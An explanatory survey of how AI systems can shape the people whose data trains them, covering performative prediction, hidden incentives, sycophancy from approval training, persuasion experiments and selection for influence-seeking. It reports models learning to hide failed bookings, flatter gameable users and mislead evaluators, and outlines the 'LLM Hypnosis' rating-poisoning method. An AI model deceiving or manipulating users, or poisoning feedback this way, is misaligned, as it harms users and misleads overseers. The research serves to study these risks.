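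Ordinary retraining does not reveal this exaggeration, because each round treats the latest data as given. In the example, each round closes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%, so retraining does not push customers further and further. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not change too much in response to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner's later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for several models that retrain at once. It also covers generative models that train on their own output, which converge if that output is a small enough part of the training data.

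A loop that converges changes people by a limited amount and then stops, so retraining alone does not cause power to accumulate when these conditions hold. That change may still matter a great deal to a customer with a higher interest rate.

### Incentives that a learner may never act on

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner starts to exploit its effect on people. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender can cause this shift by changing who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers, or by changing the interests of existing readers.

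Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, for better or worse. A good collision alarm prevents some of the collisions it warns about, so its warnings come true less often. In one set of hospital records, asthmatic patients with pneumonia appeared to be at low risk, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less, more of them could die, and the prediction would no longer hold.

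Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions that are easy to run together:

- an incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score;
- it is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training;
- it is *pursued* if the learner actually does behave that way.

An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A news feed may have an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, but a training method that adjusts each prediction only for its immediate error can hide that incentive. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because it has too little data or because working out which articles drive readers away is too hard.

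Hiding a system's incentive to influence people is less secure than removing it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe removal as changing how the system can influence people or what it gains by doing so, for instance by heavily penalising influence. Designers hide the incentive when they leave the gain in place but optimise the system as if its outputs had no effect on users. A later change to the training method could then lead the system to act on the incentive, even if the way it is scored stayed the same.

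### A prediction problem with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of whether a learner will change what it is supposed to predict. At every step, the learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss at that step. The second number has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. The learner can therefore make the first number perfectly predictable on the next step by giving a slightly worse prediction for the second number now.

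With σ² = 1, the average losses are as follows.

| Behaviour | Loss on first number | Loss on second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prediction at every step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First step of predicting just above 0.5 | 1 | about 1.25 | about 2.25 |
| Every later step of doing so | 0 | about 1.25 | about 1.25 |

By making the bad prediction, the agent loses about 0.25 now and gains 1 on the next step. Even a fairly impatient agent would therefore make it if it planned ahead, as long as its discount factor was above about 1/4.

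Plain gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, responds only to the current error, so it pulls the second prediction back to zero. The shortcut reduces the other number's error one step later, but the calculation doesn't link that reduction to the earlier prediction. In the experiments, learners using plain gradient descent almost never took the shortcut.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*. This method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also varies settings such as how fast they learn. If one learner's second prediction drifts above 0.5 by chance and stays there, its total loss drops from about 2 to about 1.25, and the method copies it. Large populations often failed the test, especially when the copying happened at short intervals.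 The loss function had not changed, so selection among learners was enough to reveal an incentive that had stayed hidden under gradient descent alone.

A second test used an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1, so constant cooperation yields 0 per step and constant defection yields −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its immediate reward and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent is giving up present reward to influence its future situation.

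The plain learners again passed and population-based training again often failed, even when it compared the learners after every step. That is surprising, since one step seems too short for any later benefit to show up. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the learners are compared.

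The same correlation can mislead *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, even though it involves no population or copying. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. But across 30 runs, including those five, it failed to learn to defect in 10. This happened only when the researchers fixed the starting position and gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Short-sighted training can therefore fail to keep an agent short-sighted, but this experiment doesn't show how often it would fail in practice.

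Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which keeps several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners, and it eliminated the Q-learning failures. But agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations had only ten learners and copying happened after every step.

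### Simulated readers

To see whether the same thing could happen in a news feed, Krueger and colleagues simulated ten types of reader and ten types of article. At every step, a recommender whose only task is to predict clicks puts one type of article at the top, and a reader clicks on something. The reader's interest in the top article's subject always goes up, because people tend to find claims more believable when they have seen them before. Readers of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how interesting they found the top article.

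Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster, and made readers' interests change both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

Some of that extra change might come from better predictions, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. The population-trained ones caused more change than the plain ones above 60% accuracy, but less below it. This may mean that only stronger learners can exploit their effect on readers, in which case a test on an early version of a system could be falsely reassuring. But the researchers call the environment an "extremely crude representation of reality", and they wrote the effect of articles on readers into it. The simulation can show that a training method increases such an effect, but not that real readers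 are this easy to change.

Context swapping did not work here. It hardly affected the amount of change when population-based training was used, and otherwise it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences in the different copies become different from one another, so what a recommender learns from one is wrong for the next. A real platform would also have difficulty finding many similar audiences that do not influence one another.

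### Which of a user's preferences count?

Training the system to give users what they want is an ambiguous solution to these problems if the system can change what they want.

Suppose a woman rates an evening of documentaries 6 out of 10 and an evening of gambling streams 2. After three evenings of streams, her tastes change, and she rates documentaries 2 and streams 10. Over ten evenings, documentaries would total 60 and streams would total 76 (three 2s and seven 10s), so a feed that maximises the ratings she gives each evening will choose the streams. By her original tastes, ten evenings of streams would total only 20, compared with 60 for documentaries, but by her final tastes the streams would total 100 and the documentaries 20.

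Going by her original tastes seems right when the feed offers gambling streams. But if it offered films in Spanish instead, which she finds tedious until she begins to follow them, a feed that respected only her original tastes would never let her learn Spanish. Every number can be the same in both cases, so we can't use the numbers to distinguish education from manipulation.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes such cases as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. This version has one for each set of preferences the person might have, so the same event can have different values under different preferences, and the system's actions can change which preferences the person has. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment in this setting and finds that each may either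 permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Common training methods can systematically reward questionable influence.

One compromise is to compare people's preferences with what they would have been without the system. Carroll and colleagues explain that treating all change as harm is a poor alternative, because people change anyway, and a news service that informs its readers changes their beliefs for the better. But it is hard to estimate how someone would have changed without a recommender, since nobody observes that.

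*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested the idea on simulated users. An unpenalised recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, but −0.08 by their original preferences and −1.09 by those they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender penalised for shifting preferences scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. Its score was about 30% lower on the first measure but far higher on the other two, so at least in this simulation, much of the users' apparent satisfaction with the unpenalised recommender came from changes it made to their preferences. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommenders on an estimated model of the users instead of the true one. However, researchers can look up simulated users' preferences directly, which they can't do with real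 users.

Krueger and colleagues prefer the weaker aim of giving the system no incentive to change people's preferences. They distinguish this from giving it an incentive to keep preferences as they are, which could lead it to interfere when a good argument changes someone's mind.

### How far can an operator steer people?

Carroll and colleagues note that a system will often have a reason to change people if it can influence them easily, but has little to gain from trying if its outputs hardly affect anyone. Longer horizons give the system more opportunity, since no recommendation can make someone addicted in one step.

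Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this ability for the firm that operates a system:

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where

- U is the group of people in question, and the sum runs over each person u in it;
- f is something the firm could do, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm;
- z(u) is what the person does now, and z_f(u) is what the person would do under f;
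- dist is a measure of how different the two are, and E is an average over chance;
- sup means the largest value that any available f can produce.

This measure resembles Dahl's, which treats power as a difference between two probabilities, but it averages over a population and uses the firm's most effective move. An investigator can get a minimum value from the effect of any single change the firm makes, without knowing the firm's goals or how its market works. Both measures depend on whose behaviour the investigator chooses to count.

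Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate learning from steering. A firm learns when it fits its model to existing data, and steers when it also chooses the model for its effect on future data. They prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering, so a firm with almost none can do little better than predict people as they are. In the earlier example, exaggerating reduced the bank's squared error by only about 0.004, because its customers' behaviour depended only weakly on its predictions.

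"Performative Power" presents a theoretical model of a market in which a monopoly has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition and outside options reduce this power, and two firms with interchangeable services can be enough to eliminate it. This agrees with Emerson's account, in which finding another source weakens dependence. But the model assumes that people can switch freely, which is less plausible for a service that holds years of their messages and photographs.

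*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in web searches. Its browser extension randomly rearranged results before the page appeared, usually within about 40 milliseconds, and recorded which position people clicked. The 85 participants used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

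When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places cut its clicks by more than half. In the 3.2% of searches where a shopping box normally appears, advertisements, shopping boxes and a demotion by one place together cut its clicks by 66%.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and promoting its own, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. The experiment imitates a mild version of that conduct, so its figures are lower bounds on what the search engine could do. The researchers had approached the participants personally, which is a reason for caution about the exact size of the effect, but the Commission had reported a similar loss of traffic for a two-place demotion in Britain.

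Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained on uncorrected clicks would therefore tend to confirm almost any order it started with. Google's own first choice still got more clicks at the top than other results did when they took its place, so position was not the only influence. Engineers can correct click data for position, but without that correction, clicks caused by a ranking would look like evidence that the ranking was right.

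The search experiment measured immediate clicks, not whether people's interests changed. Evidence on lasting change is harder to get, partly because outsiders need the platform's permission to study a working system closely and the results may embarrass the platform, as Carroll and colleagues point out. The older studies that Krueger and colleagues review are mixed, and two of them don't fit the simple account that a feed steadily cuts people off from disagreement. One followed 50,000 American internet users and found that heavier use of social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. The other found that the range of items a recommender offered its users narrowed over time.

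### An AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

Language models can become part of this loop in a different way. People ask a chatbot a question and repeat its answer in what they write, and developers later train models on that writing. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what this could do to a population's beliefs.

The analysis starts from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread. Each person begins with one independent piece of evidence about some unknown quantity, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. Everyone eventually agrees. Ideally, they would agree on the plain average of the original evidence, and the *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the consensus they reach.

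Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that has no evidence of its own. At each step, it updates its output a as

a(t + 1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

where m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and the weights reflect how much each group contributes to the training data. A low ρ means fast updating. Each person then mixes the AI's output into her own belief, with a weight β that measures how much she relies on it.

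Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority whose evidence points to 1, and one-third to a minority whose evidence points to 0. The ideal answer is 0.67. People are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without AI, the model's equations give a final consensus of 0.76, because the better-connected majority has too much influence. If everyone gives the AI half the weight (β = 0.5), with ρ = 0.5, and the majority supplies 90% of the training data, the consensus rises to 0.86. The learning gap, which is the distance from the ideal answer, roughly doubles. The minority's evidence loses influence even though the AI has no opinion on the subject and nobody designed it to favour the majority.

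If the training data instead represent the groups in proportion, the AI helps. The consensus is 0.70 when the AI keeps a tenth of its previous output at each update, and 0.68 when it keeps nine-tenths. Updating slowly works better because the AI's output stays closer to what people believed before they started influencing one another.

The main theorem concerns designers who do not know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of possibilities. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. Giving more weight to the minority is not a reliable fix for fast updating. When both groups rely on AI equally and sufficiently little, it helps at moderate levels of segregation but makes the consensus worse when segregation is very low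 or very high.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive these results mathematically and do not test them on data. Their model also keeps each person's reliance on the AI constant, so it can show influence moving from one group to another, but not an AI gaining influence because people come to rely on it more.

The paper also compares one global AI with a separate AI for each subject, trained only on people who have first-hand knowledge of that subject. The separate AIs improve beliefs on every subject compared with having no AI, and replacing them with a single global one makes beliefs worse on at least one subject. Part of this advantage comes from assuming that somebody has already worked out who knows about what. A local health service might be able to do that for its own district, but it is much harder for a company that trains one model on text from the whole internet.

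## Do systems trained on human approval learn to influence their users?

Besides training chatbots on human writing, developers ask people to rate a chatbot's answers and train the next version to earn better ratings. An answer may earn a better rating because it is more useful, or because it flatters the reader, hides a mistake or tells a worried person what they hope to hear. Putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy is usually called *sycophancy*.

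A chatbot may be able to change people's minds but have no tendency to do so unless asked. Training on human ratings might give it that tendency. Even then, its influence would build on itself only if the influence lasted and affected the ratings used in later training. There is strong evidence for the ability, weaker evidence for the tendency, and little evidence that the influence builds on itself.

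### How ratings turn into behaviour

Training on approval usually works as follows:

1. A language model that can already write fluently answers people's questions.
2. Paid annotators or ordinary users rate the answers, by choosing the better of two or by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Developers often train a second network, called a *preference model* or *reward model*, to predict these ratings.
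4. A training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
5. The developer releases the new version and collects ratings for the next round.

This procedure doesn't check why an answer earned its rating. If people more often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls their weak business plan brilliant, training makes the chatbot more likely to do so. Rating single answers rewards dependence on the chatbot less directly, because dependence develops over weeks. But a developer who also favours versions that people return to more often may reward dependence, and people who use a chatbot all day have more chances to rate its answers.

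Training can also produce different behaviour for different people, since a chatbot usually picks up some information about the person it is talking to. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users like to hear that their worst ideas are good. A frank answer gets a thumbs-up from 20% of this group and 80% of the other users, while a flattering answer gets one from 90% of the group and 50% of the others. The chatbot gets 788 thumbs-up if it is frank with everyone, 508 if it flatters everyone, and 802 if it flatters only the 20. Flattering only this group remains the best policy however small the group is. Compared with being frank with everyone, it raises the overall approval rate only from 78.8% to 80.2%, which a developer would probably take for a small improvement in quality.

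### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such a policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to give answers like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

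The researchers built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users wanted to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and gave higher ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of making it.
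- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In the politics setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, including extreme ones.

The model behaved well in almost every case before this training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers found similar behaviour in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, which ranged from smaller to larger than the first model.

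At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

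The gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model could also learn from a meaningless cue. In a version with equal numbers of both types, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the harmful habits of users who liked red. In another version, both types began with identical messages, so the model had to talk to them to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, which shows that a chatbot that guesses who will reward flattery can also harm people who wouldn't.

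One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already a poor guide, since a model trained on users of whom 2% were gameable scored the same as the original.

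The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this steering, even though its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

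### Do simulated users exaggerate the effect?

A language model simulating a user may reward bad behaviour much more consistently than people do. The settings are also artificial, since real booking tools usually work, and people who try something harmful often regret it quickly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and made no claim about how often it does.

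They mainly reply that the simulation doesn't have to describe most people. If a small minority give ratings of this kind, the 2% result suggests that a model can learn to identify them through training. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Misleading an annotator should be harder than misleading a user, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator.

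This reply is stronger on the number of gameable users than on how clear their signals are. In the simulation, users of the same type behaved alike, and most versions gave the model a cue to their type. When the cue was subtle and the model had only one turn, it struggled to tell the two types apart, but a second turn solved the problem. Real ratings are surely noisier, so the simulation cannot show how much data a company would need before the same thing happened.

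### GPT-4o in April 2025

Real users' ratings contributed to a public failure on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published in April, OpenAI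 admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also relied on users' approval when deciding whether to release the update. It tested the new version on a small number of users, measuring their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. A flattering model could do well on all of these. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because of the good results from users.

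After users complained, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI also said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

The episode fits the account of how ratings reward flattery, but OpenAI made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. The episode does show that people notice and dislike crude flattery when everyone gets it. A model that flattered only a small minority would probably cause far fewer complaints.

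People's attachment to GPT-4o later affected a decision about the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested. Some preferred the way GPT-4o wrote, while others described losing a friend or companion. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it.

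The users therefore delayed the retirement but did not prevent it. They were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Their attachment to GPT-4o was enough to make it harder for OpenAI to remove, even if the model was not trying to stay in use. A developer that has to replace a model for safety reasons could face the same kind of pressure, and presumably more if the model is more important to people's lives.

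### What users approve of in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of human grades, although that is a forgiving test on a four-level scale.

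Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because it is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each distortion. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user that his relatives are secretly watching him, call someone's partner toxic, or write every message in a romance for the user to send unchanged.

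Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

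The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, the user had typically sent a message the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell it so.

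Distorted beliefs usually began with a user's suspicion or hope, and rarely with something the chatbot invented. Users asked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and they built on it. Such a chatbot influences people mostly by strengthening what they already think, which makes its influence hard to separate from their own thinking.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user showed signs of having acted against their own values or accepted a value judgment that was not their own, probably because those signs often included regret. People can penalise a chatbot for misleading them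 only if they realise it has done so.

These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who like to be agreed with may give more thumbs-up. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or who leaves ratings.

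The researchers then tested whether a preference model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into giving such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as the answers overall. This is evidence against the simple view that any training on approval makes a chatbot steadily more manipulative. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that one might expect from the raw ratings, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

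### How persuasive chatbots are when asked to persuade

Language models can change people's opinions as well as agree with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that had been instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

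Models moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving them personal information about the participant had a smaller effect, adding less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In one part of the experiment, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a far larger commercial model achieved without the method. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. A developer who wanted a persuasive chatbot could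 therefore train one without an especially large model. But training on approval has a different goal, and people may give their highest ratings to a chatbot that doesn't change their opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human debaters at persuasion. Participants discussed British policy issues by text and were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

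| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

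The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited its replies to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

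In a final study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These experiments are strong evidence that models can persuade strangers in text, at least when people are willing to chat for ten minutes or so. Because the researchers told every model what to argue for, the experiments don't show whether models tend to persuade people without being instructed to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this ability could benefit whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their models will defend.

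### Does the influence last, and does it return to the system?

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. Among participants in the 2026 research who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

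These figures describe the effect of a single conversation on each issue. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may be influenced again before the earlier effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

For influence to build on itself through training, people whom a chatbot has changed would have to give ratings that reward further change. There is evidence for parts of this loop. In the Claude data, conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs got better ratings than average, and OpenAI used clicks from users to help train a widely used model. But none of these studies follows the same people through several versions of a chatbot to test whether its influence on them grows. OpenAI also stopped the loop quickly once it saw the result, which would be harder to do if the change were gradual or affected few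 people.

Users can also influence a system through their ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM Hypnosis* how one person with an ordinary account could change a model for everyone. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement if it lands heads and a false one if it lands tails, then gives a thumbs-up only to the false one. The coin flip makes the model's answer vary, which matters because a rating teaches the model little if it would have given the same answer anyway. When the developer retrains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's, it can start repeating the false statement to users who never entered the coin-flip prompt.

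Hillel and colleagues used this method to implant facts about imaginary animals, false financial news and insecure programming habits in small open models. A few hundred malicious ratings could be enough, and the models' general abilities hardly changed. The training sets were small and one example in ten was malicious, so a company that collects millions of ratings and filters out suspicious ones may be harder to attack. However, Hillel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, in which case a large dataset alone would offer little protection.

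## Does selection favour influential systems even when nobody intends it?

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only days because users noticed the flattery and complained. A less obvious trait might have survived into later versions, and other companies might have copied it if it attracted customers. This process resembles natural selection, and it could make influential systems more common even if no developer wants them and no system plans ahead.

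In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and AI development meets them at three levels.

| Level | What varies | How traits carry over | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
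| Behaviours within training | Attempts at the same task | Weight changes make similar attempts more likely | Reward |
| Model versions within a company | Versions with different data or settings | The next version reuses the winner's weights, data or design | Test scores, user ratings, running costs |
| Products in a market | Rival companies' systems | Companies update their own products and imitate successful ones | Sales, renewals, the cost of switching |

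Selection at different levels can favour different systems. A company may reject a version in testing that customers would have kept, or it may give customers' ratings more weight than expert testers' doubts, as happened before the GPT-4o update. The experiments with population-based training showed that selection at one level can also bring out behaviour that stays dormant under selection at another.

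### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose two versions of an AI assistant for shops start with equal market shares. In each round, shopkeepers keep one version 5% more often than the other because it is awkward to remove from their accounts. After t rounds, the ratio of its share to the other's is 1.05ᵗ. It holds 62% of the market after 10 rounds and 92% after 50. If it had started at 1%, it would hold 10% after 50 rounds and 57% after 100.

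This calculation assumes perfect inheritance. If 2% of the copies lost the trait in every round, for instance because engineers redesigned that part, its share would level off at 58%. If 10% lost it, the trait would die out despite its advantage. Selection can therefore sustain a trait only if its advantage is large enough to offset the losses in copying.

The arithmetic of selection is the same for any trait, including honesty. People disagree about whether influence and resistance to removal are among the traits that spread.

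### Policies that score well for the wrong reason

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that training could select for systems that seek influence. He uses the word broadly, to include control over resources and institutions as well as persuasion. His argument has six steps:

1. Training tries out a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well.
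2. If AI keeps improving, some of these policies will understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal.
3. A policy whose goal is influence would then score well, because scoring well is a good way to obtain influence.
4. The score therefore doesn't distinguish this policy from one with the intended goal.
5. Many different goals give a policy reason to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target, so training may find influence-seeking policies more often.
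6. Once these policies are in use, they are hard to remove. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence.

The third and fourth steps follow fairly easily from the second. The fifth is much less certain, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. Training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to help. But later, a little more influence-seeking might raise the score as much as a better understanding of the goal would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

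Like the theorems about power-seeking, the fifth step relies on counting possible goals and doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each one. The argument is also hard to test, because Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless at first, and to change their behaviour only when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Years of useful, apparently harmless behaviour would be only weak evidence against his argument.

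A simpler case shows what the fifth step depends on. In some attempts at a task, a model might reason about how its work will be graded and act accordingly, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Suppose it does this in 1 attempt in 1,000, and these attempts receive an average reward of 0.8, while ordinary attempts receive 0.4. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward, the odds of reward-seeking double every round, and after ten rounds it makes up just over half of all attempts. But training also improves ordinary attempts. If their average reward reaches 0.8 after three rounds, reward-seeking stops spreading at less than 1% of attempts.

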